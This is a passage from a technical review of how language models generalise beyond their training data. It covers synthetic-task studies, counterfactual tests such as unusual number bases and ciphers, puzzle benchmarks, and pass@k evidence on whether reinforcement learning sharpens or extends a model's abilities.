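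Models also failed when the length changed. Those trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. Those trained on tasks with a given number of steps failed on tasks with a different number. To change the format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the prompt. Insertions hurt performance most. Changes to the letters or the named operations hurt it more than changes elsewhere, as one would expect, because those tokens contain the problem.

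Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/2n),

where n is the number of training examples, B is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The inequality limits how badly a model can do, although, like the guarantee for density shifts, it offers no protection under a complete support shift. It does not imply that a model must do badly when Δ is large, so the theorem is consistent with the failures but does not predict them.

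Zhao and colleagues found similar weaknesses in all the models they trained from scratch, which had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights. They also fine-tuned two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, by training them further on a narrow set of examples, and saw the same trends. A lack of size alone therefore does not explain the failures, which partly answers the common objection that tiny models may reveal little about large ones.

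But the training data had very little variety, and even a model with 3 billion weights practised only three tasks. The two existing models had seen far more during pretraining, but fine-tuning on a few rigid patterns may teach a model to repeat those patterns instead of using its wider knowledge. The experiments therefore do not show whether a model trained on thousands of operations would learn to combine them freely.

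### When variety leads a model to the rule

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the diversity of the training data. In their main task, three tokens show a pattern, and the model must complete a second example of it. The answer to "cat dog dog, sun hat" is "hat", because the pattern is ABB, while the answer to "cat dog cat, sun hat" is "sun", because the pattern is ABA. The actual tokens were arbitrary symbols in new combinations each time, so the model had to work out the rule from its prompt. They trained networks of about 90 million weights from scratch, using the architecture of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

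A model could solve this task by learning the rule or by relying on statistical regularities among particular tokens. To tell these apart, Li and Webb altered the model's internal activity, much as Anthropic's researchers did when they exchanged Texas for California. They averaged the activity at the third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. Then they changed the activity on a new ABA prompt:

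new activity = old activity − ABA average + ABB average.

This should make the model give the ABB answer if it represents the rule separately from the tokens. Li and Webb's "flip rate" is the share of prompts on which the answer switches. It was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more, although the number of training prompts was always 2 million. Models with small vocabularies could also complete new prompts correctly, but apparently by another method.

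Training on more patterns also raised the flip rate, as a larger vocabulary did. With a vocabulary of 100, the rate rose from 5% with two patterns to 95% with ten, measured when each model first reached 95% accuracy. When Li and Webb trained the models with small vocabularies for much longer, the flip rates of those models eventually rose sharply too, so variety affects how soon a model learns the rule as well as whether it does.

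Li and Webb then tested whether this helped on prompts that could not have occurred in training. In the most extreme version, half the tokens appeared only as A in training and the other half only as B. A model could then learn which tokens signal ABA and which signal ABB, without comparing any tokens. At test time, they reversed the two groups, so a model relying on those signals would give the wrong answer. Under this support shift, models with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while models with a large vocabulary generalised well.

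One plausible reason is that the rule becomes the simpler solution. A model with a vocabulary of 10,000 would have to learn 10,000 separate associations, whereas comparing the third token with the first two works for all of them. The sparsity argument of Aaronson and colleagues also supports this explanation, because a rule that depends only on whether tokens match needs very few features.

The type of network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seem useful for handling abstract symbols, then trained a plain multilayer perceptron, which lacks the attention mechanism that transformers use to relate tokens. With a vocabulary of 10,000, the perceptron also reached a flip rate of 100%, but it took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

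A second task gave similar results. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the correct continuation is "tall", so the model must keep track of which description belongs to which name. The flip rate was 23% with the smallest vocabulary (5 tokens) and near 100% with all larger ones.

These results offer one explanation for the failures that Zhao and colleagues found. A model trained on only three tasks can learn a separate procedure for each, but this becomes inefficient when the tasks vary greatly. Li and Webb, and Voigt and colleagues, changed the diversity of the training data while keeping the number of examples fixed, so their experiments show that diversity caused the better generalisation. The kind of diversity also matters. Training on varied curves did little to prepare a model for varied structures, while a larger vocabulary helped a model apply a rule to tokens in unfamiliar roles.

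However, Li and Webb tested only whether models could apply a practised rule to a new arrangement of tokens, which is much easier than discovering a rule that was absent from training. They also doubt how far the result carries over to large models. Their networks developed the internal components that pretrained language models use to infer a rule, but not the ones those models use to apply it. Nobody knows how the change from using statistics to using rules happens when a model trains on a vast mixture of data and then goes through post-training.

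### From orbits to gravity

A model trained on plentiful data may still fail to find the rule that generated that data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence lists the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, and the model learned to predict the next position. It predicted positions almost perfectly in solar systems that were not in its training data, with an R² above 0.9999.

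In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could also predict the positions of planets very accurately, because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that have nothing to do with ellipses. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their model had learned anything like it.

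The researchers could not read a law of gravity directly from the model's 109 million weights, so they extracted one in stages. First, they fine-tuned the model to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples, and the model predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on data from 10,000 solar systems to predict the strength of the force. Finally, they used symbolic regression, a computer search through many possible formulas, to find the combination of m₁, m₂ and r that best matched the model's predictions.

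The search did not find Newton's law. One formula it returned, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), makes no physical sense. Vafa and colleagues repeated the search on five samples, each containing many solar systems, and got five different formulas. To check that the method could find Newton's law, they applied it to a comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, and it recovered the correct law for every sample.

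They also fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small artificial tasks whose correct answers were always simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different physical states and different answers for orbits in very similar ones. So its problems were not limited to predicting forces.

The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but when a sun is much heavier than its planets, that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit. A list of positions therefore contains very little information about the mass, and only the comparison model received the masses, so even a transformer that had learned Newtonian mechanics could misjudge the strength of the force. This cannot explain the whole failure, because such a transformer would still make the force weaken with the square of the distance, and three of the five formulas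 do not include distance at all.

Another reply is that the model could predict the orbits without computing forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why forces did not emerge, and describes a transformer with a Keplerian model, which fits the parameters of an ellipse instead of computing forces. In the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, the planets do not pull on one another, so a model that fits ellipses well enough can make excellent predictions without representing gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* argues that a transformer needs only a few simple, general assumptions, built into the model or its training, to learn the correct model, but cannot learn it without them. This fits the earlier finding of Xu and colleagues that a network extrapolates well when its design suits the problem, although the assumptions here contain much less of the answer.

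Experiments with the board game Othello give more direct evidence that models learn what their predictions require. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on lists of moves from millions of games, and the networks' top choice for the next move was legal about 90% of the time or more. They then fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board from the moves so far. The reconstructed boards often had pieces of the wrong colour on some squares, but these incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The model had kept track of enough of the position to choose a legal move, and pretraining did not reward it for getting the rest right.

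In both cases, the models did well on new examples of the task they were trained for and badly on a new task that depended on the same facts. Accurate predictions therefore don't by themselves show general understanding. But each model had learned only one task, whereas the web text used to pretrain language models includes explanations, calculations and arguments as well as raw observations. A language model can learn Newton's law from a textbook, so it might be able to use the law even if it couldn't work it out from orbits.

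### Whether one test predicts another

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model that does well on one out-of-distribution test tends to do well on others, as it would if the ability to generalise were a single quality. The researchers used two families of existing language models, OPT and OLMo 2, giving up full knowledge of the training data in exchange for larger models and real sentences. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as "an animal is resting" follows from "a dog is asleep on the sofa". The researchers fine-tuned each model on between 32 and 128 examples from one dataset, then tested it on seven others.

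The table compares the largest model from each family after fine-tuning on 128 examples from a dataset called MNLI. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test | OPT, 30 billion weights | OLMo 2, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the familiar dataset) | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| SciTail (science questions) | 74.7% | 53.7% |
| HANS (built to expose superficial cues) | 59.3% | 61.5% |
| ANLI (written to fool earlier models) | 53.0% | 68.3% |

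The two models are nearly equal on the familiar dataset, but OPT is far better on SciTail and OLMo 2 is far better on ANLI. A simple correlation between test scores would hide such differences, because a model that improves on the original task usually improves somewhat on everything. Boglioni and colleagues therefore tested each model many times during fine-tuning and calculated, for each test,

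residual = actual accuracy − accuracy expected from the score on the familiar dataset.

They then checked whether the residuals on different tests were related. For some pairs of tests they were, but the relationship for the same pair could be positive in one model and negative in another. Larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones.

Some of this inconsistency may be noise, because OPT's accuracy was close to 50% on several tests, and when a model is nearly guessing, its residuals vary more or less at random. But the largest OLMo 2 model was well above 50% on most of the tests, and its residuals showed no clear pattern either. The study covers only one kind of language task, and Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the models had seen any of the tests in pretraining. They recommend using several out-of-distribution tests before making claims about how well a model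 generalises. A researcher who used only SciTail would have concluded that OPT generalises better than OLMo 2, while one who used only ANLI would have concluded the opposite.

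## Familiar problems with changed details

Outsiders can't choose a commercial language model's training data, but they can test how it generalises by choosing its questions. One method is to take a kind of problem that is common online and change the details that make it familiar, while keeping the reasoning needed to solve it. A model that uses a general procedure should do about as well on the altered version, while one that depends on having seen the usual version should do worse. The difference in scores is a matched gap, provided the change hasn't made the problem harder.

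In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89, and neither column carries. Base nine has no digit for nine, so a column carries when it reaches nine. In base nine, 7 + 2 therefore gives 0 and a carry of 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also makes nine, so the answer is 100. Only the carrying point has changed, and anyone who understands why people carry at ten can work it out.

### Arithmetic in an unusual base

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built altered versions of 11 tasks. For example, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess, and retuned a guitar before asking for chords. They also asked simpler questions to check whether a model had understood each change. For arithmetic in base nine, they asked it to name the next whole number. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 90% of these right. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums.

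| Base | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for steps | Steps, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

How common a base is explains these scores better than how hard it is. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16 and hardly ever use 9 or 11, and GPT-4 did far better in base 8 than in base 9, although 8 is further from 10. Base 9 may still be harder than base 10, and Wu and colleagues accept that they could not match the difficulty perfectly. GPT-4 also did worse when a familiar programming convention was changed. It correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when it was told that lists were numbered from 1 instead of 0.

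Newer models do much better with unusual bases. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested four OpenAI models on small number puzzles in different bases, and GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all of them. o1-mini is an early reasoning model, meaning it was trained to write out long working before it answers. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reproduces such working for 66 + 50 in base seven. The model converts the numbers to base ten (48 and 35), adds them to get 83, and converts the result back to base seven (146). This is recombination, since the model reduces an uncommon task to steps it learned in training. Some newer tests use longer problems, and *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes base-seven addition and multiplication with up to ten digits.

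### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 2 turns "cat" into "ecv". Decoding works the same way for all 25 possible shifts, but some are far more common online than others. Message boards use a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for a first example.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on sentences encoded by shifting each letter along the alphabet. For each shift, they gave it 100 sentences, the size of the shift and an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2% with a shift of 2, and under 3% with each of the remaining shifts. Difficulty cannot explain why the model managed shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2.

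GPT-4 was also less accurate when the correct answer was improbable. On one cipher, its accuracy was 51% when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" On a cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The answer is fluent English but has little to do with the letters in the prompt.

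A year later, the same researchers tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found that it did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). It scored 100% when forming a word from the first letters of a list of words, compared with 76% for GPT-4. When it had to use the second letters, it scored 99.9%, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

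The gap between common and rare tasks returned when the tasks became harder. o1-preview was better at sorting words that all began with the letter i into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It was also better at decoding ciphers with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the hidden sentence was improbable. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Reasoning training had therefore removed most of the effect of task frequency, but less of the effect of answer probability. But o1-preview dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models decode ciphers.

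### School mathematics with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Because it is widely available, a high score may partly reflect a model having seen the problems in training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty written by people. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that gave a high probability to the text of the original problems, which suggests that these models had partly memorised those problems. The strongest models showed little or no drop.

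In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then automatically filled in each template in 50 ways. This produced 50 sets of 100 questions, each set requiring the same reasoning as the original questions. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names.

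Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. Part of their evidence is that scores varied widely between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B, a small Google model. But chance alone could produce that much variation. If a model has an 85% chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions will typically differ by about 16 points. The spread shows that the model makes mistakes, but not that it has memorised anything.

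The drop from the original questions is better evidence of memorisation, although finding it in 21 of 25 models is less conclusive than it may seem, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If the original numbers happened to be slightly easier, most models would show a drop even without memorisation. Mirzadeh and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing new numbers from similar ranges. The drop was also negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8b, so it was not a general feature of language models even in 2024.

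Adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65%. Suppose a baker makes 24 buns on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and six of them are slightly lopsided. The total is still 54, but a model might subtract the six. Giving the models several solved examples did not fix the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that the training data probably consisted mostly of problems in which every detail was needed. A pupil used to such problems could make the same mistake.

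### Puzzles that grow longer

Making a puzzle larger can also make it unfamiliar. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023, but the rule for choosing each move stays the same.

Several of the Apple researchers behind *GSM-Symbolic* used this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). They compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that did not write out long reasoning. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both failed completely on the largest. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning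 models began to write less reasoning instead of more, although their output limit allowed them to continue. Including the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of these failures came from the test's design. A full list of moves for the largest towers was too long for the models' output limits, and some outputs included a note that the list was being cut short. In another puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who could be left with whom. This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the test still counted the models as failing. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote one correctly.

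Both objections are right about the largest puzzles, but they don't explain some of the failures on smaller ones. At ten tokens per move, the ten-disc solution would take about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000, yet accuracy had already collapsed at that size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also solve the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed to get three pairs across the river, which can be done in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that river puzzles of this size are rare online. The river puzzle may also be harder because it requires searching for safe moves, while the tower only requires repeating a rule.

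A model can also know the method and still fail on long puzzles. If it gets 99.9% of moves right, it will complete all 1,023 without an error only 36% of the time. This would explain why supplying the method helped so little, but not why the models wrote less reasoning. Lawsen's program is weak evidence that models know the method, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could have recalled the code.

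### Best performance and reliable performance

A model that solves a problem once may fail on the next attempt. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, then over four attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)⁴, and chance of four successes = p⁴.

For p = 0.8, these are 99.8% and 41%. The first, which pass@4 estimates, measures the model's best performance, and the second its reliable performance.

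Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and all five reached 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best, with 92.4%.

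The score falls from about 97% to 86% because a family counts as passed only if all 16 answers are right, from four attempts at each of four variants. The fall is not a familiarity gap, since Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions throughout and did not make some variants more familiar than others. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would pass only 61% of families, well below the actual 86%, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain families.

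Those families are mostly visual. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). This is partly because 58% of the exam's questions include an image. But extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text, as one would expect if the model misread the image before reasoning.

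The exam concentrates on known weaknesses, so the 86% is not a success rate on everyday questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly at least once in four attempts. Even a low error rate can matter for a model working without supervision because, as Rojas notes, small errors compound over a long task. If a model got each step right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would fail a 23-step task more often than it succeeded.

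### Memorisation or practice

People also depend on practice. Most adults understand alphabetical order, yet they recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people would do worse at arithmetic in base nine under time pressure but could get it right with enough time to work and check. They did not test people. Without human scores on the same problems, we cannot tell from the size of a model's drop in score whether it relies on familiarity more than a person does.

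How a model improves is more informative about whether it has memorised answers or learned a procedure. Memorised decimal sums would not help in base nine, even with more time or guidance, whereas a poorly practised procedure should improve with both. When GPT-4 was prompted to work step by step, adding 16 worked examples raised its accuracy in base nine from 38.6% to 88.4%. Its results on longer decimal sums also suggest that it had learned a procedure. The training data could easily have contained sums for all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 still got 83.4% of four-digit sums right.

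A model can also combine memorisation with a general procedure. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that GPT-4 could decode shift ciphers almost perfectly when the task used numbers instead of letters, so it had the basic ability. With letters and written steps, its accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, which suggests that it was following a procedure and making occasional errors. But accuracy jumped at 13, the most common shift, even though 13 requires the most counting if one can count in either direction. To get this advantage, a model may only need to know that "gur" stands for "the" with a shift of 13, or which letter replaces which.

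The model o1-preview formed words from second letters as accurately as from first letters but used far more tokens, much as a person takes longer over an unfamiliar version of a task. Its errors in decoding improbable sentences are a different problem, because the decoding rule was the same for every sentence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training to predict text still biases the model towards likely answers. People similarly overlook misprints because they expect the correct word, but someone decoding a cipher letter by letter can check each letter against the encoded text.

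It is also hard to interpret why a gap disappears. Base-nine sums were never entirely absent from the web, so the original test involved a density shift rather than a support shift. The test has since become more familiar. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), for example, uses a dataset of sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Newer models may do better because they have learned a more general idea of a number base, or because they were trained on sums in more bases. An altered problem can distinguish these explanations only if developers have not already trained the model on that kind of alteration.

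## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

The reasoning model o1-preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, handled rare tasks much better than GPT-4. That training may have given the model new abilities, or it may only have made it reliable at things it could already do occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. The difference matters because pretraining teaches a model to predict existing text, whereas reinforcement learning could in principle lead it to methods that nobody has written down.

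### Learning from checked answers

Given a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model writes, say, eight attempts, each with its own reasoning. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and scores it 1 or 0. The training procedure then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. For programming tasks, the scoring program runs the code against a set of tests.

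GRPO, a widely used version of this method, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

adjustment ∝ (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success counts for +1.73 and each failure for −0.58. If all eight fail, no score differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

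The main reason to expect reinforcement learning only to sharpen a pretrained model's existing abilities is that a solution the model never produces can't earn a reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go, where reinforcement learning did find new strategies from scratch. A language model therefore relies on its pretraining to produce attempts worth scoring, and most departures from what it learned in pretraining produce nonsense.

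One argument that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities is that it can make each step of a long solution more reliable. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will succeed about once in a million attempts, so in practice nobody will see it succeed. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the long problem 12% of the time, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

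### Success over many attempts

To tell sharpening from extension, researchers compare a model before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. For each problem they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. With ten attempts, two of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

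A model can win at k = 1 and lose at k = 256. Suppose a test has two problems, and the model has these chances of solving each on a single attempt:

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

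Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better at small k, but the base models they started from caught up with or overtook them as k grew. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion weights, on 821 competition problems that were not in its reinforcement learning data.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
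|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model was almost three times as accurate on a single attempt but solved about 43 fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. Its answers had also become less varied. Yue and colleagues restored the variety by making the trained model choose its words more randomly, but it still did worse than the base model when both had many attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, known as distillation, raised the score for every number of attempts.

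However, the base model did not always score higher. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms, and pass@256 on the same test ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. So any loss in the range of problems a model can solve depends on the algorithm and the length of training. It is more certain that none of these fairly short runs clearly increased the number of problems the model could solve.

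### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues sampled for each problem. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns more generally that many attempts can produce accidental successes when there are few possible answers. Such accidents would make a base model look more capable than it is.

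Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. On AIME it had one for five of six, after they excluded a problem they found ambiguous. The programming results followed the same pattern, and guessing is very unlikely to produce code that passes every test. So guessing can't explain the whole effect.

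Even reading a model's reasoning can still leave doubt about whether it has mastered a problem. In one solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct, the base model uses a sound method but makes two addition errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel out, so it still reaches the right answer, 73.

Pass@k also can't prove that a problem is beyond a model, because it only measures what the model can solve within a fixed number of attempts. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. With unlimited attempts, a language model would eventually solve almost any problem, because it gives almost any text some tiny probability.

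### Problems the base model never solved

Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would change their result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained for longer and concluded that it does. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically two-dimensional letter puzzles. But it cautions that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell what a model has learned and why.

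Sun and colleagues built a cleaner test from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text language for describing the factories, so no model could have seen solutions written in it. In one type of puzzle, the factory must accept only tapes containing a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

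Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because every attempt scored zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test tape that a factory handled correctly. With partial credit alone, the model almost never produced a complete solution, but it came close enough to succeed occasionally. After they switched back to all-or-nothing scoring, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

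Reinforcement learning clearly solved problems here that had been out of reach, but it needed partial credit for answers that were nearly right. With the same training, the model still scored zero on a harder type of puzzle. The ability may also be less new than the starting score of zero suggests. Finding a sequence in a string is a standard programming exercise, so the model could have learned to express a familiar method in an unfamiliar language.

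Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed this uncertainty by generating the pretraining data themselves. Their model learned to rewrite strings of letters by applying one rule at a time. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and it was scored only on the final letter and the format. Its answers were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

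The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. The trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts, although its reinforcement learning had included only easier levels. It had learned to turn "bae" directly into "a", and to apply several independent rules at once. These shortcuts were absent from pretraining, and the model reused them across problems.

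Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts. Fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then stalled, because it trained the model to copy whole attempts, including invalid steps that happened to lead to the right letter. Reinforcement learning also used the failed attempts, making steps that were common in them less likely.

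The base model already knew the individual rules, so its score of zero partly reflects the length limit. Still, reinforcement learning recombined those rules into valid procedures that the pretraining data did not contain, so it did more than make old solutions more frequent. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, so the effect isn't limited to models trained from scratch.

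### What the model must already know

Both sides could be right about different problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this with a model of 100 million weights and artificial word problems in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained the model on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

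On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 both on those and on problems with 15 to 20, which neither stage of training had included. The largest gain was 42%. Training on much harder problems failed because the model had almost no successes to learn from. The lack of improvement on short problems is weak evidence for sharpening, because pass@128 was already close to its maximum there. That objection doesn't apply to Yue and colleagues' competition problems, where the base model still failed on almost a third.

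Zhang and colleagues also changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning could transfer the model's skills to a new setting that made up 1% of pretraining, even though the pretraining examples in that setting had only two operations and the test problems had up to 20. It could not do so when the new setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less.

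A further experiment added mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model continues to predict text, but from data closer to the target tasks. For the same amount of computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Putting most of the computation into reinforcement learning worked best on those problems, while a small share was enough for the model to answer slightly unfamiliar ones reliably.

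Studies disagree about whether a model must see examples of combined skills before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that practice at applying one function to the result of another carried over to a different task, provided the model already had that task's basic skills. Training the model to predict text from the same data did not have this effect. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts achieved nothing unless the model had first seen worked examples with two parts. One possible reason is that a model that never combines skills successfully has no successes to learn from.

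Once a model can combine two skills, longer combinations seem easier. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on two-part mathematics problems and tested them on three-part ones. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with 30 billion weights scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%.

### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

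In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) separate three kinds of generalisation in mathematics, based on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems per experiment, then tested it on related problems that differed in one of three ways.

| What changes | Example of a training problem | Example of a test problem | Typical result on test problems |
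|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is harder | Count the rectangles in an octagon | Count the rectangles in a dodecagon | Clear gains, which shrink as problems get harder |
| It combines two skills | Find the highest common factor of two numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the highest common factor of two polynomials | Little or no gain |
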